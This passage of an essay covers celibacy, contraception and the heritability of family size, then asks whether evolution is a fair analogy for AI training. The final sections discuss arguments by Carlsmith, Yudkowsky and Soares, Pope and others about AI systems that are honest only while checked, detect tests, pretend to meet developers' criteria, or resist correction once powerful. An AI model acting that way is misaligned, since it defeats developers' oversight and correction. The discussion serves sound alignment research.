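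In the model, celibacy is inherited genetically, although the researchers think it is most likely passed on by culture. Von Pein and colleagues object that a genetic model cannot explain a cultural practice without further justification. They are right that the model doesn't show how the practice spread, but it can show which choices would serve parents' inclusive fitness. Parents may make those choices without thinking about genes. Tibetan parents' stated motives include religious merit, a monk's advice about a sick child and the wish to keep a herd undivided. A parent who wants the household to prosper could easily end up with more grandchildren.

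### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

If celibacy reduces competition between siblings, it should be more common where families have property to divide. Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026), in *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, searched ethnographies of 352 societies and found lifelong religious celibacy in 51. It was more common in monogamous societies than in those where men could have several wives, and probably more common where people inherited land. Monks were more likely where the groom's family paid heavily at marriage, and there was weaker evidence that nuns were more likely where the bride's family did.

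Some societies do not fit this pattern. Hindu societies, for example, have almost no nuns, although dowries in India have been a severe burden on families with several daughters. Religion also accounted for more of the variation in celibacy than shared ancestry did, which makes sense if parents can send a child to a monastery only if their religion has monasteries. The study did not measure how many children people had, so it supports the idea that families use celibacy to deal with competition over property, but not the idea that doing so gives them more descendants.

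In medieval and early modern Europe, parents could keep an estate whole by placing some children in the Church. A comparison of French noble families suggested that the line with more celibates was more likely to survive, but it covered only two families. Micheletti and colleagues report that European records have not shown whether the parents or siblings of celibates had more descendants than other people.

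It is even less clear that relatives benefit when an adult freely chooses to become a priest. In nineteenth-century Ireland, families with a son in the seminary were larger and richer than others and more likely to own land, so the other sons at least had a farm to share. In the United States today, Catholic priests tend to come from large but relatively poor families. If a man's parents have little to leave, his brothers gain little when he gives up his share. Because he decides for himself, he would also need two extra nephews or nieces to make up for each child he might have had.

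The Shakers, a Protestant sect that began in England around 1747 and moved to America in 1774, required all members to be celibate. They lived in communal villages and relied on converts to replace members who died or left. In the first half of the nineteenth century they had about 4,000 to 6,000 members. Only two were left after Sister June Carpenter died in Maine in November 2026, according to *One of three remaining Shakers has died* (Enking, 2026). I know of no evidence that the Shakers' celibacy led their relatives to have more children.

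### How celibacy spreads without children

A religious order can grow without any births if its members persuade enough outsiders to join. Suppose each celibate would recruit *n* people in a lifetime if everyone else were still a layperson. When a share *x* of the population is already celibate, each recruits only about *n*(1 − *x*). The share stops changing when every celibate recruits exactly one replacement:

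*n*(1 − *x*) = 1, so *x* = 1 − 1/*n*

If *n* is 1.18 and laypeople have enough children to keep the population steady, celibates settle at about 15% of the population. This is close to the share of monks among Amdo men, even though the calculation doesn't include any benefit to celibates' brothers. A high rate of celibacy is therefore not evidence that celibacy helps relatives. If *n* is below 1, as it evidently was for the later Shakers, the order dwindles.

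Celibacy may even help an order to recruit. Monks have no children to feed, so they have more time to teach. Some anthropologists have also suggested that practices that require sacrifice convince others that religious specialists are true believers. A preacher who has given up family life for his faith may therefore be more persuasive than one who has given up nothing, and so attract more followers.

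Selection can oppose this process only through genes that make some people more likely to take vows. Suppose that 1% of each generation becomes celibate, and that these people are on average one standard deviation more devout than the whole population. Because they have no children, the average devotion of parents is about 0.01 standard deviations lower than that of all adults. If the heritability of devotion is 0.1, the breeder's equation gives a fall of 0.001 standard deviations per generation, or about 0.1 over the hundred or so generations since monastic orders began, which is too small to notice. With a heritability of 0.5, the fall over the same period would be 0.5 standard deviations, which would make vocations rarer but probably not end them. If devout laypeople also had slightly larger families than others, there might be no fall.

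The effect is weaker still when parents choose which son will be a monk. If they choose by birth order, the boys they send may be no more devout than their brothers. In that case, the monks' childlessness doesn't make genes for devotion any rarer, because their brothers are just as likely to carry them. Selection could still act on whatever inclines parents to send sons away, through the number of grandchildren those parents have.

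### Which vows pass the test?

None of these forms of celibacy clearly meets all four conditions. Sending a son to a monastery, as in Gansu, may not meet the first, because the parents may not have fewer descendants as a result. Even if better data showed that they had fewer grandchildren, we would still need evidence that their willingness to send a son was heritable.

Many vows of celibacy that adults take for themselves probably cause a large net loss of fitness, and some monastic traditions are old enough for selection to have had an effect. But we don't know how much genes influence who takes such vows, and teaching can recruit new celibates in every generation even if genes have no influence.

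The Shakers very probably meet the condition that celibacy lowers fitness, but they have existed for only about ten generations. A shortage of converts is enough to explain why they have nearly disappeared, so their decline is not evidence that selection removes celibacy.

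## Why has selection not stopped people using contraception?

Unlike the Shakers, most people who use contraception have children, though fewer than they could raise. The pill went on sale in 1960, only two to three generations ago, so even very strong selection would have had almost no visible effect so far. Suppose a genetic variant makes people more willing to take the pill, and each copy lowers fitness by 10%. If the variant made up 90% of the copies of its gene in 1960, it would still make up about 87% today.

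### Small families before the pill

People limited births long before 1960. Henneberg and Rühli mention withdrawal and periodic abstinence as older methods. Women in one Catholic farming community in nineteenth-century Poland had about six children each, compared with about ten among the Hutterites, a Protestant sect that opposes birth control. Later marriage and longer breastfeeding may explain part of this gap. According to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, families in most of Europe began to get smaller in the second half of the nineteenth century, five or six generations ago.

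Fertility can also decline without easy access to modern contraception. Aitken (2024), in *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*, reports that Albania banned contraception until 1992, yet its births per woman fell from about 6.5 in 1960 to 2.0 in 2002. Albanians evidently had other ways to limit family size, and reasons to use them.

Elsewhere the fall was even faster. In East Asian economies such as South Korea and Singapore, births per woman went from more than five to two or fewer in about 20 years, and in China this took 23 years. Of the 136 countries where women had more than five children on average in 1960, 44 have since dropped below replacement level, the roughly 2.1 children per woman that keep a population's size steady. They took 47 years on average, though this figure leaves out the slower countries that are still above replacement level.

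Genetic change cannot explain this fall in family size. Twenty years is less than one human generation, so many of the women who had two children were daughters or younger sisters of women who had five. Selection also favours larger families, because a woman with five surviving children passes on more copies of her genes than a woman with two. Any genes that incline people towards small families should therefore have become rarer as family size fell.

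The number of children who survive to have their own has fallen less than the number of births. Aitken estimates that Neolithic women had four to six children on average, at least half of whom died before they could have children themselves. A couple who raise two children today are therefore not far behind their ancestors. But selection depends on how many they raise relative to other couples alive now, some of whom raise five.

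### Why did people want fewer children?

Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, compares several explanations. One is evolutionary mismatch, the idea that people still pursue sex and status, but contraception now separates sex from births and many routes to status leave little time for a family. Colleran notes that many evolutionary psychologists hold this view, but that almost no theoretical work applies it to fertility decline.

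Behavioural ecologists focus more on what it takes to raise a child who will do well. A ten-year-old on a small farm can help by herding goats, but in an economy that rewards education, parents may support a child's schooling for twenty years, and each additional child leaves less for the others. Parents may therefore choose to have fewer children and equip them better.

Researchers who study cultural evolution look for an explanation in how people learn. Copying successful people is usually a good way to acquire useful skills. But if teachers and managers reached their positions partly by postponing children, people who imitate them may end up with small families too. Another proposal is that relatives encourage one another to have children, and that people hear less of this encouragement when work takes them away from their kin.

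These explanations are compatible, and Colleran suggests that different ones may account for how small families began, how they spread and why they last. For example, schooling might give city professionals a reason to have two children, and villagers might copy them before schooling brings much benefit in the village. The early decline in Europe counts against a version of the mismatch explanation that relies on modern contraceptives alone.

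Aitken gives falling child mortality a central role, because parents who expect all their children to survive need fewer births. Infant deaths and births per woman have fallen together very closely worldwide since 1960 (*R*² = 0.94), but this is weaker evidence than it looks because any two things that decline steadily for sixty years will correlate strongly.

### Do small families pay off later?

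Parents who invest more in fewer children might be following a good evolutionary strategy. Their children would inherit more and marry better, and after a few generations the family might have more descendants than if the parents had raised six. Alternatively, the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan has argued that parents may care about their children's status because status used to lead to more surviving grandchildren, even though it no longer does.

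Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested these ideas in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, using the Swedish records mentioned earlier. They followed 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929, and all their registered descendants, up to the end of 2009.

Children from small families did better in society. Those from families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families of seven or more, after adjustment for the parents' social position and other differences at birth. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. These advantages were greatest in families that were already well off, and most of them persisted in weaker form for two more generations.

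Members of the cohort who had more children also had more grandchildren and great-grandchildren, and the relationship was almost a straight line. If a moderate number of children had been best in the long run, the line would have flattened or turned down for the largest families.

Some of the great-grandchildren were not yet born in 2009, and many living descendants had not finished having children. Goodman and colleagues therefore also estimated each person's long-term fitness as

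*W* = Σ *rᵢvᵢ*

Here *rᵢ* is the person's relatedness to descendant *i*, and *vᵢ* is the number of further children that descendant could expect at 2009 birth and death rates. A daughter who could expect one more child would add 0.5 to the total, and so would a grandson who could expect two more. The correlation between this estimate and a person's number of children was 0.84. People in the cohort had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would have maximised *W*.

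People who had six children may have been healthier or had more help than those who had two, so the data do not prove that any particular couple would have gained by having more. But the pattern was the same among people from richer and poorer homes, and the benefit of a small family would have to be very large to reverse it. To have as many grandchildren as a couple with four children, a couple with two would need each child to have twice as many children as the other couple's did. Sweden's welfare state may also make large families unusually safe.

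Restraint may have worked better in the past. *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, a study of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, found evidence of a trade-off between how many children a mother bore and how well those children survived and reproduced. A tendency to hold back when children would be hard to support could have been useful then and could still influence people who could easily support more, which fits Kaplan's account.

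Limiting births therefore meets the first condition for the bold persistence inference, a net loss of fitness, much more clearly than play or music does.

### How strongly does selection favour larger families now?

Selection can respond to the loss of offspring from contraception only if differences in family size are partly genetic. Long, steady selection may once have used up most of that genetic variation. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) describes a study of Danish twins in which the heritability of women's family size was close to zero before the shift to small families, but reached 0.4 to 0.5 during it.

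One possible reason, which the sociologist Richard Udry suggested in 1996, is that inherited differences in temperament have little effect on family size where custom dictates when people marry and how many children they have. A woman who adores babies will then have about as many as her sister who does not. These differences have more effect when both women can choose, so birth control may have given selection some of the variation it needs to act against small families.

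Estimates of the heritability of family size in modern populations are mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, though Henneberg and Rühli cite one of about 0.15. Early estimates were especially uncertain. The statistician Ronald Fisher doubled a correlation of about 0.2 between British upper-class parents and children to get a heritability of 0.4. But *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes an early study of the same class in which the correlation between mothers and daughters ranged from 0.21 to 0.04, depending on which marriages were included. Mills and Tropf (2015), in *The Biodemography of Fertility*, note that parents also pass on education and economic status, which affect family size. Twin studies try to separate these influences from the effects of genes.

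Iain Mathieson and colleagues (2023) studied about 785,000 people of European ancestry and found 43 places in the genome where variants were linked to how many children people had, or to whether they had any. Some of these variants affect the timing of puberty, first birth or menopause, so they may change family size without changing people's views on contraception.

Education also plays a part. Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) found that Icelanders with more of the genetic variants linked to longer schooling had fewer children and had them later. Among people born between 1910 and 1990, the average genetic score for schooling fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. Jonathan Beauchamp (2016) found a similar pattern in Americans born between 1931 and 1953, and estimated that selection was reducing schooling by about six weeks per generation. Actual schooling rose by far more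 than that over the same period, because schools and jobs changed much faster than genes did.

The breeder's equation shows how fast selection could raise family size itself. Let *m* be the average number of children and *V* the variance. If we count each parent once per child, a mother of four counts four times and a childless woman not at all, so the average family size among parents comes to *m* + *V*/*m*. Subtracting *m* gives a selection differential of *V*/*m*, so

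*R* = *h*²*V*/*m*

With an average of 2 children, a variance of 2.25 and a heritability of 0.15, *R* is 0.15 × 2.25/2, or about 0.17 children per generation. This is an upper limit. If the genes affect family size only when women carry them, selection acts only through mothers, and *R* is half as large.

The next table applies the same heritability to three real groups. Henneberg and Rühli give the Polish figures, and *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* gives the Chilean ones.

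| Group | Average children | Variance | Maximum rise per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 2.00 | 2.25 | 0.17 |
| Women in Nur, rural Poland, 1963 | 3.63 | 5.46 | 0.23 |
| Chilean women past childbearing age | 2.67 | 1.85 | 0.10 |
| Primary teachers in Koło, Poland, 1978 | 2.65 | 0.72 | 0.04 |

The figure for the teachers is rough because there were only 31 of them, but it illustrates how selection weakens as families become more alike in size. If everyone had exactly two children, selection through family size would stop.

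### Why the environment does not stand still

A rise of 0.17 children per generation would add about 0.12 children in twenty years. In South Korea and Singapore, social change reduced the average family by three children in the same length of time, about twenty-five times as much.

Social change also alters which genes affect family size. Collins and Page list conscientiousness among the traits that may affect it. In 1970, a forgetful woman taking the pill was more likely than a careful one to have an unplanned child, so selection may have slightly favoured forgetfulness. This advantage disappears among women who use a contraceptive implant, which works for years without their having to remember anything.

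The resemblance between parents and children in family size has changed too. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* looked at the link between the size of the family a woman in France grew up in and how many children she has. After adjustment for social and economic differences, the link was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* found that estimates of heritability varied considerably between decades and tended to be lower when families were larger. A projection that uses one heritability for a whole century is therefore at best an approximation.

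### What if technology stopped changing?

Bostrom's thought experiment avoids this difficulty by holding technology and social organisation fixed. In the illustration above, if the variance kept pace with the average and the heritability stayed the same, the average would rise from two children to five in about 18 generations, or 500 years. This is short by evolutionary standards, but much longer than the pill has existed.

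The thought experiment does not specify what people would come to want. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes AI systems that want reward for its own sake from those that seek it as a means to power. Other systems earn reward without aiming at it, because what they want happens to lead to it.

The descendants of people alive today might differ in similar ways. Some might want to spread their genes, as Bostrom suggests, and would queue at sperm banks. Others might have large families to get something else, such as heirs for a farm or a place in heaven. And some might like babies more than we do, or dislike taking pills, without caring about their genes.

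Selection seems most likely to respond to contraception first by strengthening feelings people already have. People already differ in how much they like babies, and selection can act on such differences straight away. We know of no inherited variation in a direct desire for genetic success. Birth rates could therefore recover completely while people remained as indifferent to inclusive fitness as they are now. That would count against the hope that longer optimisation will make a mind want what it was optimised for.

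Bostrom adds that culture might change faster than genes. Ideas that favour large families and forbid birth control could spread because the people who hold them have more children to teach. His example is the Hutterites, whose women had nine children on average. Birth rates would then rise without any genetic change.

### Will birth rates recover?

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled the decline in births as the spread of new ways of life. According to Collins and Page's summary, children in the model get their preferences from their parents but can adopt a way of life from anyone they meet. People who would prefer a small family still have a large one if nobody around them has a small one. Once somebody introduces small families, the practice spreads quickly and births fall. The people who still choose large families then make up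 a growing share of each generation, and births rise again.

The recovery happens only if no new ways of life appear that lead the children of large families to have small families themselves. If such ways of life keep appearing quickly, low birth rates can last in the model.

Collins and Page started from the United Nations' population forecasts, which assume that once a country's birth rate has stopped declining, it will fluctuate around a long-term average. They replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation and a heritability of 0.3. They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. This makes *V*/*m* always 1, so the average family size rises by 0.3 children per generation whatever its current level.

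This raises their median projection for 2095–2100 to an average of 2.21 children per woman worldwide, compared with 1.82 under the United Nations' method. In Europe the figures are 2.46 and 1.83. The world's population reaches 12.4 billion in 2100, 1.1 billion more than without heritability. With a heritability of 0.15, selection would raise births only half as fast. If social change also reduced the average by 0.3 children per generation, that would cancel the effect of selection in their model.

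Collins and Page accept that new technology or customs could delay the recovery in fertility. But they argue that these would have to differ in kind from earlier ones, because the growing part of the population consists of people who kept having children despite the earlier ones.

Short-term changes in births are easy to mistake for the effect of selection. In *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, Collins and Richards (2012) proposed that a recent rise in births in developed countries was the start of a broad recovery. By 2024 Aitken saw no sign of one in the most advanced economies. The usual measure of births per woman can rise when women stop postponing children, even if they have no more children in the end. The failed forecast is weak evidence against the long-run theory, because selection at the rate Collins and Page assumed would have added only about 0.12 children per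 woman over those twelve years.

### What if the children leave?

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, raise a more basic objection. Parents with many children may fail to pass on their liking for large families. Let *F* be the average number of daughters of a woman in a high-fertility group, and *p* the share of those daughters who have large families themselves. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

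*pF* < 1

A group whose women have 1.2 daughters each is above replacement level. But if only 80% of the daughters follow their mothers, *pF* is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, and each generation is 4% smaller than the last.

Even if a high-fertility group gains recruits, the population may still shrink. In an example from the paper, women outside the group have an average of 0.33 daughters, and a quarter of those daughters join it. The group eventually makes up about three quarters of the population, yet the population still shrinks by about 1.3% per generation. A demographer who compared mothers with daughters would find a clear resemblance in family size and might wrongly conclude that the population was bound to grow.

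The result is sensitive to the numbers. If 85% of the group's daughters followed their mothers instead of 80%, the population would grow by about 4% per generation. Arenberg and colleagues do not deny that such a group could arise. Among many groups, selection would favour those that were best at keeping their children in the group, as well as those that had the most children.

They also argue that groups with many children are having fewer and fewer. They examined surveys from 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60% of the world's births. In all but two countries, women born in recent decades had fewer children by the age of 30 than women born earlier. When they divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town, they found the same decline in every group. In the United States, religious women still have more children than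 others, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer than women born in the 1940s.

Arenberg and colleagues consider these trends hard to reconcile with Collins and Page's model, in which average fertility can only rise after a country's decline is complete. Transmission within families can also speed up a decline. *Aggregating the Fertility Transition*, which uses data from 40 developing countries, found that changes in how closely daughters' family sizes resembled their mothers' first sped up the decline and later slowed it.

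The economist Robin Hanson compared the two kinds of forecast in *How Long Will Population Fall?* on Overcoming Bias. Collins and Page assume that, apart from selection, births will soon level off not far below replacement level, whereas other researchers think they may fall much further. In a reply there, one of the two described heritability as a force acting against the decline, and accepted that it was a fair question whether births would climb back above replacement level. This claim is more cautious than the title of their paper suggests, and easier to defend.

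Selection may be most likely to raise birth rates again through small groups that have very large families. Hutterite women once averaged nine children, or about four and a half daughters, so the group could have lost three quarters of its children in every generation and still grown. But Hutterite families have shrunk by about half since the mid-twentieth century.

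## Where does the comparison with training a neural network break down?

Yudkowsky and Soares use contraception and sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies the evolved taste for sugar but supplies almost no energy, as examples to explain how training an AI could go wrong in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their chapter on the subject is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". Robin Hanson's review on Overcoming Bias, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the lesson as being that we can infer little about what a mind will want in other conditions from knowing that selection or training produced it.

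By analogy, an AI rewarded for helpful answers might come to want something that merely went along with them during training. With more power, it could find ways to get that thing that help nobody. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes a passage from the book which says developers will be unable to predict what their training really rewards, which motives develop, or how the AI acts on those motives once it can do more. The passage also calls the resulting preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

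The persistence inference relies on the same comparison as the proxy inference. People's love of music is evidence about AI only if training treats useless behaviour roughly as selection does. Critics have pointed out at least five differences between the two processes, some of which would make training much better than selection at removing such behaviour. That advantage applies mainly to behaviour that lowers the score, because neither process acts directly against a habit that doesn't affect the score.

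### Shaping a learner or shaping a mind

Gradient descent adjusts the network that produces the behaviour, whereas selection adjusts a genome, which builds a brain that then learns for itself. Pope (2023) makes this difference the main objection to the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain updates itself twice a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation. Selection then adjusts the genes once.

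Gradient descent can act on learned behaviour more directly than natural selection can. Suppose a man plays so much chess that he has fewer children than he otherwise would. No gene contains the rules of chess, so selection can only act on the inherited tendencies that made the game attractive to him, such as a love of competition, and those tendencies may be useful elsewhere. If a network is penalised during training because it keeps bringing up chess when it should be answering questions about tax, gradient descent can change the connections that produce the remarks about chess.

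Training should therefore remove counterproductive habits more thoroughly than selection does, so the persistence of such habits in humans is weaker evidence that they would persist in a network. This advantage is limited because a network's parameters usually contribute to many behaviours at once. A change that suppresses the chess might also make the network worse at explaining strategy in other games, much as a mutation that lowers testosterone has several effects.

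Pope also disputes the usual account of the human example, in which evolution trained humans on the savannah and their behaviour then went wrong in a modern world of sweet shops and contraceptives. People learn all their lives, and those alive today did their learning in the modern world. Pope therefore describes ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs of the same learning system on different data. We should expect two such runs to produce different behaviour, so we can learn little from the difference about what one trained network will do in a new situation.

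This is a good point about people who grew up with modern technology, but it does not cover every case. Many women who started taking the pill in the early 1960s had reached adulthood without it. They had to learn about the pill, but they already wanted sex without pregnancy, and the pill gave them a new way to have it. Their case is fairly close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear from an AI that acquires new powers after its training.

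### How much can one step teach?

Natural selection depends on variants that arise by chance, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to change every parameter. The two processes also differ in how much they can store. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the human genome at 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, which is more than 15,000 for every bit in the genome, so genes can't specify them one by one.

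The table compares the genome with Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. The model's size is based on two bytes per parameter.

| | Human genome | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| What the process adjusts | 3 billion bases | 405 billion parameters |
| Storage | 0.75 gigabytes | 810 gigabytes |
| One round of adjustment | A generation | A batch of text |

The information a species can gain from selection in one generation is also limited. If a population can lose half its young before they breed and still sustain itself, selection chooses one half over the other, which supplies about one bit of information. Robert Worden calculated in 1995 that all of a species' traits together could gain only a few bits per generation. The figure on the book's website is likewise "a handful".

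That may be too low for species that reproduce sexually. The physicist David MacKay showed in a 2003 textbook that a population gains roughly one bit per generation through mutation alone, but can gain up to about √*G* bits if it also mixes its genes through sex, where *G* is the size of the genome in bits. If 100 million bits matter, the limit is around 10,000 bits per generation. MacKay's model assumes that the effects of genes on fitness add up. Michal Hledík, Nick Barton and Gašper Tkačik derived a more general limit in 2022, which depends on the population's size and the strength of selection, so no single figure applies to every species.

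Even 10,000 bits is little compared with what a network can get from text. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). If each token supplied two bits that the network had failed to predict, a batch of a million tokens would supply two million bits. If a habit made the predictions slightly worse, training would push against it in batch after batch.

Reinforcement learning can be much less informative. If developers only mark each task as a pass or a fail, one attempt supplies at most one bit of information, however long it took. Suppose an AI agent passes after 500 actions, ten of which were pointless. A simple form of reinforcement learning makes all 500 more likely next time. If the ten slightly reduce the chance of passing, that shows up only over many attempts.

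In reinforcement learning, pointless actions are reinforced when they occur alongside useful ones, much as the ability to use ribose sometimes benefited from occurring alongside useful mutations in Lenski's bacteria. A wasteful habit may therefore last longer than the precision of gradient descent suggests, though an agent can make thousands of attempts in the time a human takes to grow up.

### Why selection had to make do with general drives

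Yudkowsky and Soares think the genome's small capacity affected what kind of people evolved. Our ancestors benefited from looking honest and friendly. The genome was too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is safe, so selection produced people who, at least sometimes, care about honesty for its own sake. Similarly, genes for real friendship were a simple way to make someone who looks like a good friend.

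Gradient descent can instil a vast number of separate patterns of conversation. In principle, it could make a network honest only where dishonesty would lower its score. If so, people may have general drives such as friendship and curiosity partly because natural selection could not confine them to situations where they aided reproduction, as training might. This difference should worry anyone who hopes that an AI will keep such drives because humans did.

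Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent also has some bias towards simple solutions, so it might find a general habit of honesty before a thousand exceptions. They add that natural selection can sometimes find deeper tricks because it can change how genes construct the whole organism, whereas gradient descent only sets the values within a fixed design.

A large capacity may also allow more clutter. A network with hundreds of billions of parameters can hold a useless pattern without necessarily giving up a useful one. Limited space wouldn't reliably prevent clutter anyway, since the human genome is small and much of it is still repetitive DNA with no known function.

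### Breeders, dogs and foxes

Developers choose the texts, tasks and rewards used to train a neural network, whereas nobody chose the environment in which humans evolved. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that animal breeding would therefore be a better analogy than natural selection. He expects that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably have turned out that way, at least across the range of abilities that humans have now.

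In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich develop a similar comparison in reply to Dan Hendrycks, who argued that natural selection would make AI systems selfish. They point out that breeding satisfies Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, yet the outcome depends on what the breeder wants. When a dog attacks people, breeders often kill it or keep it from mating, so many breeds have become meek and obedient.

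Boudry and Friederich count an animal as domesticated to the extent that humans control its reproduction. By this standard AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. House cats are less domesticated, because most choose their own mates. But a domesticated animal can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army that selected AI systems for lethality would also be domesticating them in this sense.

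Breeding can preserve a trait that natural selection would remove. A farm duck can keep its flight muscles, which take energy to maintain, while somebody feeds it, and a lapdog can live happily in a flat although it would starve in a forest. Developers who want a playful AI can likewise reward it for playing. If it stays playful, they have chosen that outcome, so its playfulness is no evidence that optimisation spares useless behaviour. Developers can also penalise a harmless mannerism that natural selection would never have removed. How thoroughly training removes useless behaviour therefore depends partly on what developers choose to reward and penalise.

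Developers may also get traits they did not ask for. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment in Siberia, breeding only the tamest silver foxes. His successor, Lyudmila Trut, reported that by the tenth generation 18% of the pups were in the tamest category and actively sought human contact. Some of the foxes also had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, which nobody had selected for. Selection for tameness may not explain all of these traits, because some were already present on the fur farms that supplied the founding animals. Still, the foxes became tame quickly, which is encouraging for developers who know what they want and can recognise it.

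Developers may find it difficult to tell whether a network is honest. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ. A developer who rewards an AI's answers is limited in the same way as an animal breeder. Two networks that give the same answers get the same reward, even if one is honest and the other is honest only while someone is checking. Unlike breeders, developers have some tools for examining internal workings, but these give only a partial picture.

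A dog is also unlikely to work out what its breeder is selecting for, whereas an AI that understood the criteria could pretend to meet them. Boudry and Friederich reply that the AI would already need selfish aims to do this, so the pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, who argued that selection would create the selfishness. It is less reassuring to a developer, because the unwanted aim could have come from somewhere else, and Boudry and Friederich say that their argument does not rule out such disasters.

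Those who prefer the original analogy also object to the comparison with breeding because breeders can try out a dog in the kind of home where it will live, whereas developers can't realistically test how an AI would behave if it had the power to ignore them. They would have to give it that power or convince it that they had done so. Contraception similarly gave people an option their ancestors had never had. Christiano accepts that breeding for friendliness would eventually fail, but expects this to happen only at a level far beyond present human abilities, provided that careful people supervised throughout.

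### Does it help to understand the aim?

Carlsmith points out that our ancestors lacked the concept of inclusive fitness. Without it, nobody had even a weak desire for inclusive fitness, so selection had no variation in that desire to act on. By contrast, a network that already represents honesty might need only a modest change for that concept to start guiding its behaviour.

But understanding an aim is different from having it. The book's website points out that someone can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk, and a network can likewise predict a kind person's words without being kind. Imitation therefore doesn't guarantee good motives, though they could still be likely once developers deliberately reward the behaviour that would follow from them.

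A more serious difficulty is that the network will also have concepts close to the intended one. Being honest, seeming honest and saying what the developers will approve of usually lead to the same answer, so rewarding that answer could strengthen any of the three. Humans have some neighbouring concepts too. Many people have wanted a large family or a name that lives on, which is different from wanting to maximise inclusive fitness.

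If a network understands what its developers dislike, training could remove useless behaviour faster. When they penalise digressions in answers about tax, the network may also stop digressing in answers about medicine. Natural selection has no equivalent, since a mutation that makes someone indifferent to cards won't make his cousins indifferent to dice. But the same understanding might let a network recognise when developers are testing it and drop the habit only then, and its motive for the habit might remain after training.

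### Correcting mistakes after release

Pope attributes the sudden growth of human abilities to culture, which lets people build on what earlier generations learned. He estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes even if each generation passes on only one ten-thousandth of what its members learn. Nothing intervened when people used what they had learned to avoid having children. To reproduce this situation, a developer would have to build a learner whose own objective left out everything the developer cared about, give it a billion times as much optimisation as the process that built it, and leave it unsupervised. Pope considers this a needless and obviously dangerous design.

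Training should also be more thorough than selection because developers can resume it after they release a model. Even when a common gene variant lowers fitness by 10%, selection needs more than a thousand years to make it rare. A company that discovers an unwanted habit in its chatbot can collect examples and begin correcting it the same week. Evolutionary lag best explains why contraception persists, and it has no close counterpart in a system that developers keep retraining.

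Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, writing on the website of their AI company Mechanize, think this undermines the book's conclusion. They write that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, noticed problems and fixed them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that engineers can learn this way only while an AI is too weak to resist. Once it could kill everyone, they say, the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to fix it. Barnett and colleagues reply that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and they think people would still have time to learn from their mistakes with an AI that powerful.

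Later correction is more reliable when the fault is visible. Users can notice a chatbot's flattery in ordinary conversation, but a fault that appears only when an AI has an unusual opportunity may show no sign beforehand. Developers also can't retrain every copy of a model after releasing its parameters to the public. Pope's account allows for rapid change by other means, such as AI systems that do AI research or gather their own training data, though Pope expects such changes to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and easier to study in advance.

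### When the two processes coincide

Despite these differences, the two processes are mathematically related. Buckman notes in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under a handful of assumptions, the expected change in any trait under evolution follows the gradient of fitness, the direction in which fitness rises fastest. Gradient descent similarly moves in the direction in which a measure of error falls fastest.

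A simple case shows why. Let a genome be a list of numbers, *x*, with fitness *f*(*x*). The parent leaves one exact copy of itself and one mutant, *x* + *m*, and only one of the two survives. Suppose that the mutation is tiny and equally likely to go in any direction, and that the mutant's chance of survival is one half plus a constant, *k*, times its advantage in fitness. For a tiny mutation this advantage is about *m* · ∇*f*, where ∇*f* is the gradient. The average change in the genome is then

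E[*m*(½ + *k m* · ∇*f*)] = *kv*∇*f*

Here E is the average over all possible mutations, and *v* is the variance of the mutation in each direction. The ½ drops out because mutations in opposite directions cancel, leaving a step along the gradient.

Real evolution meets none of these assumptions. Genomes are strings of separate letters, mutations can have large effects, and sexual populations mix genes from many individuals. Fitness also changes with the environment and with what other individuals do. The calculation leaves out learning within a lifetime, so it applies to genes but not to learned habits.

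Even where selection and gradient descent produce the same average change, their individual steps are very different. In a space with *d* dimensions, a random change typically has only about 1/√*d* of its length along any given direction. With 405 billion parameters, that is about one part in 640,000. Selection depends on many random steps averaging out, whereas gradient descent estimates the useful direction directly from each batch.

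Russell Lande's 1979 version of the breeder's equation, which covers several traits at once, describes another difference:

Δ*z* = *Gβ*

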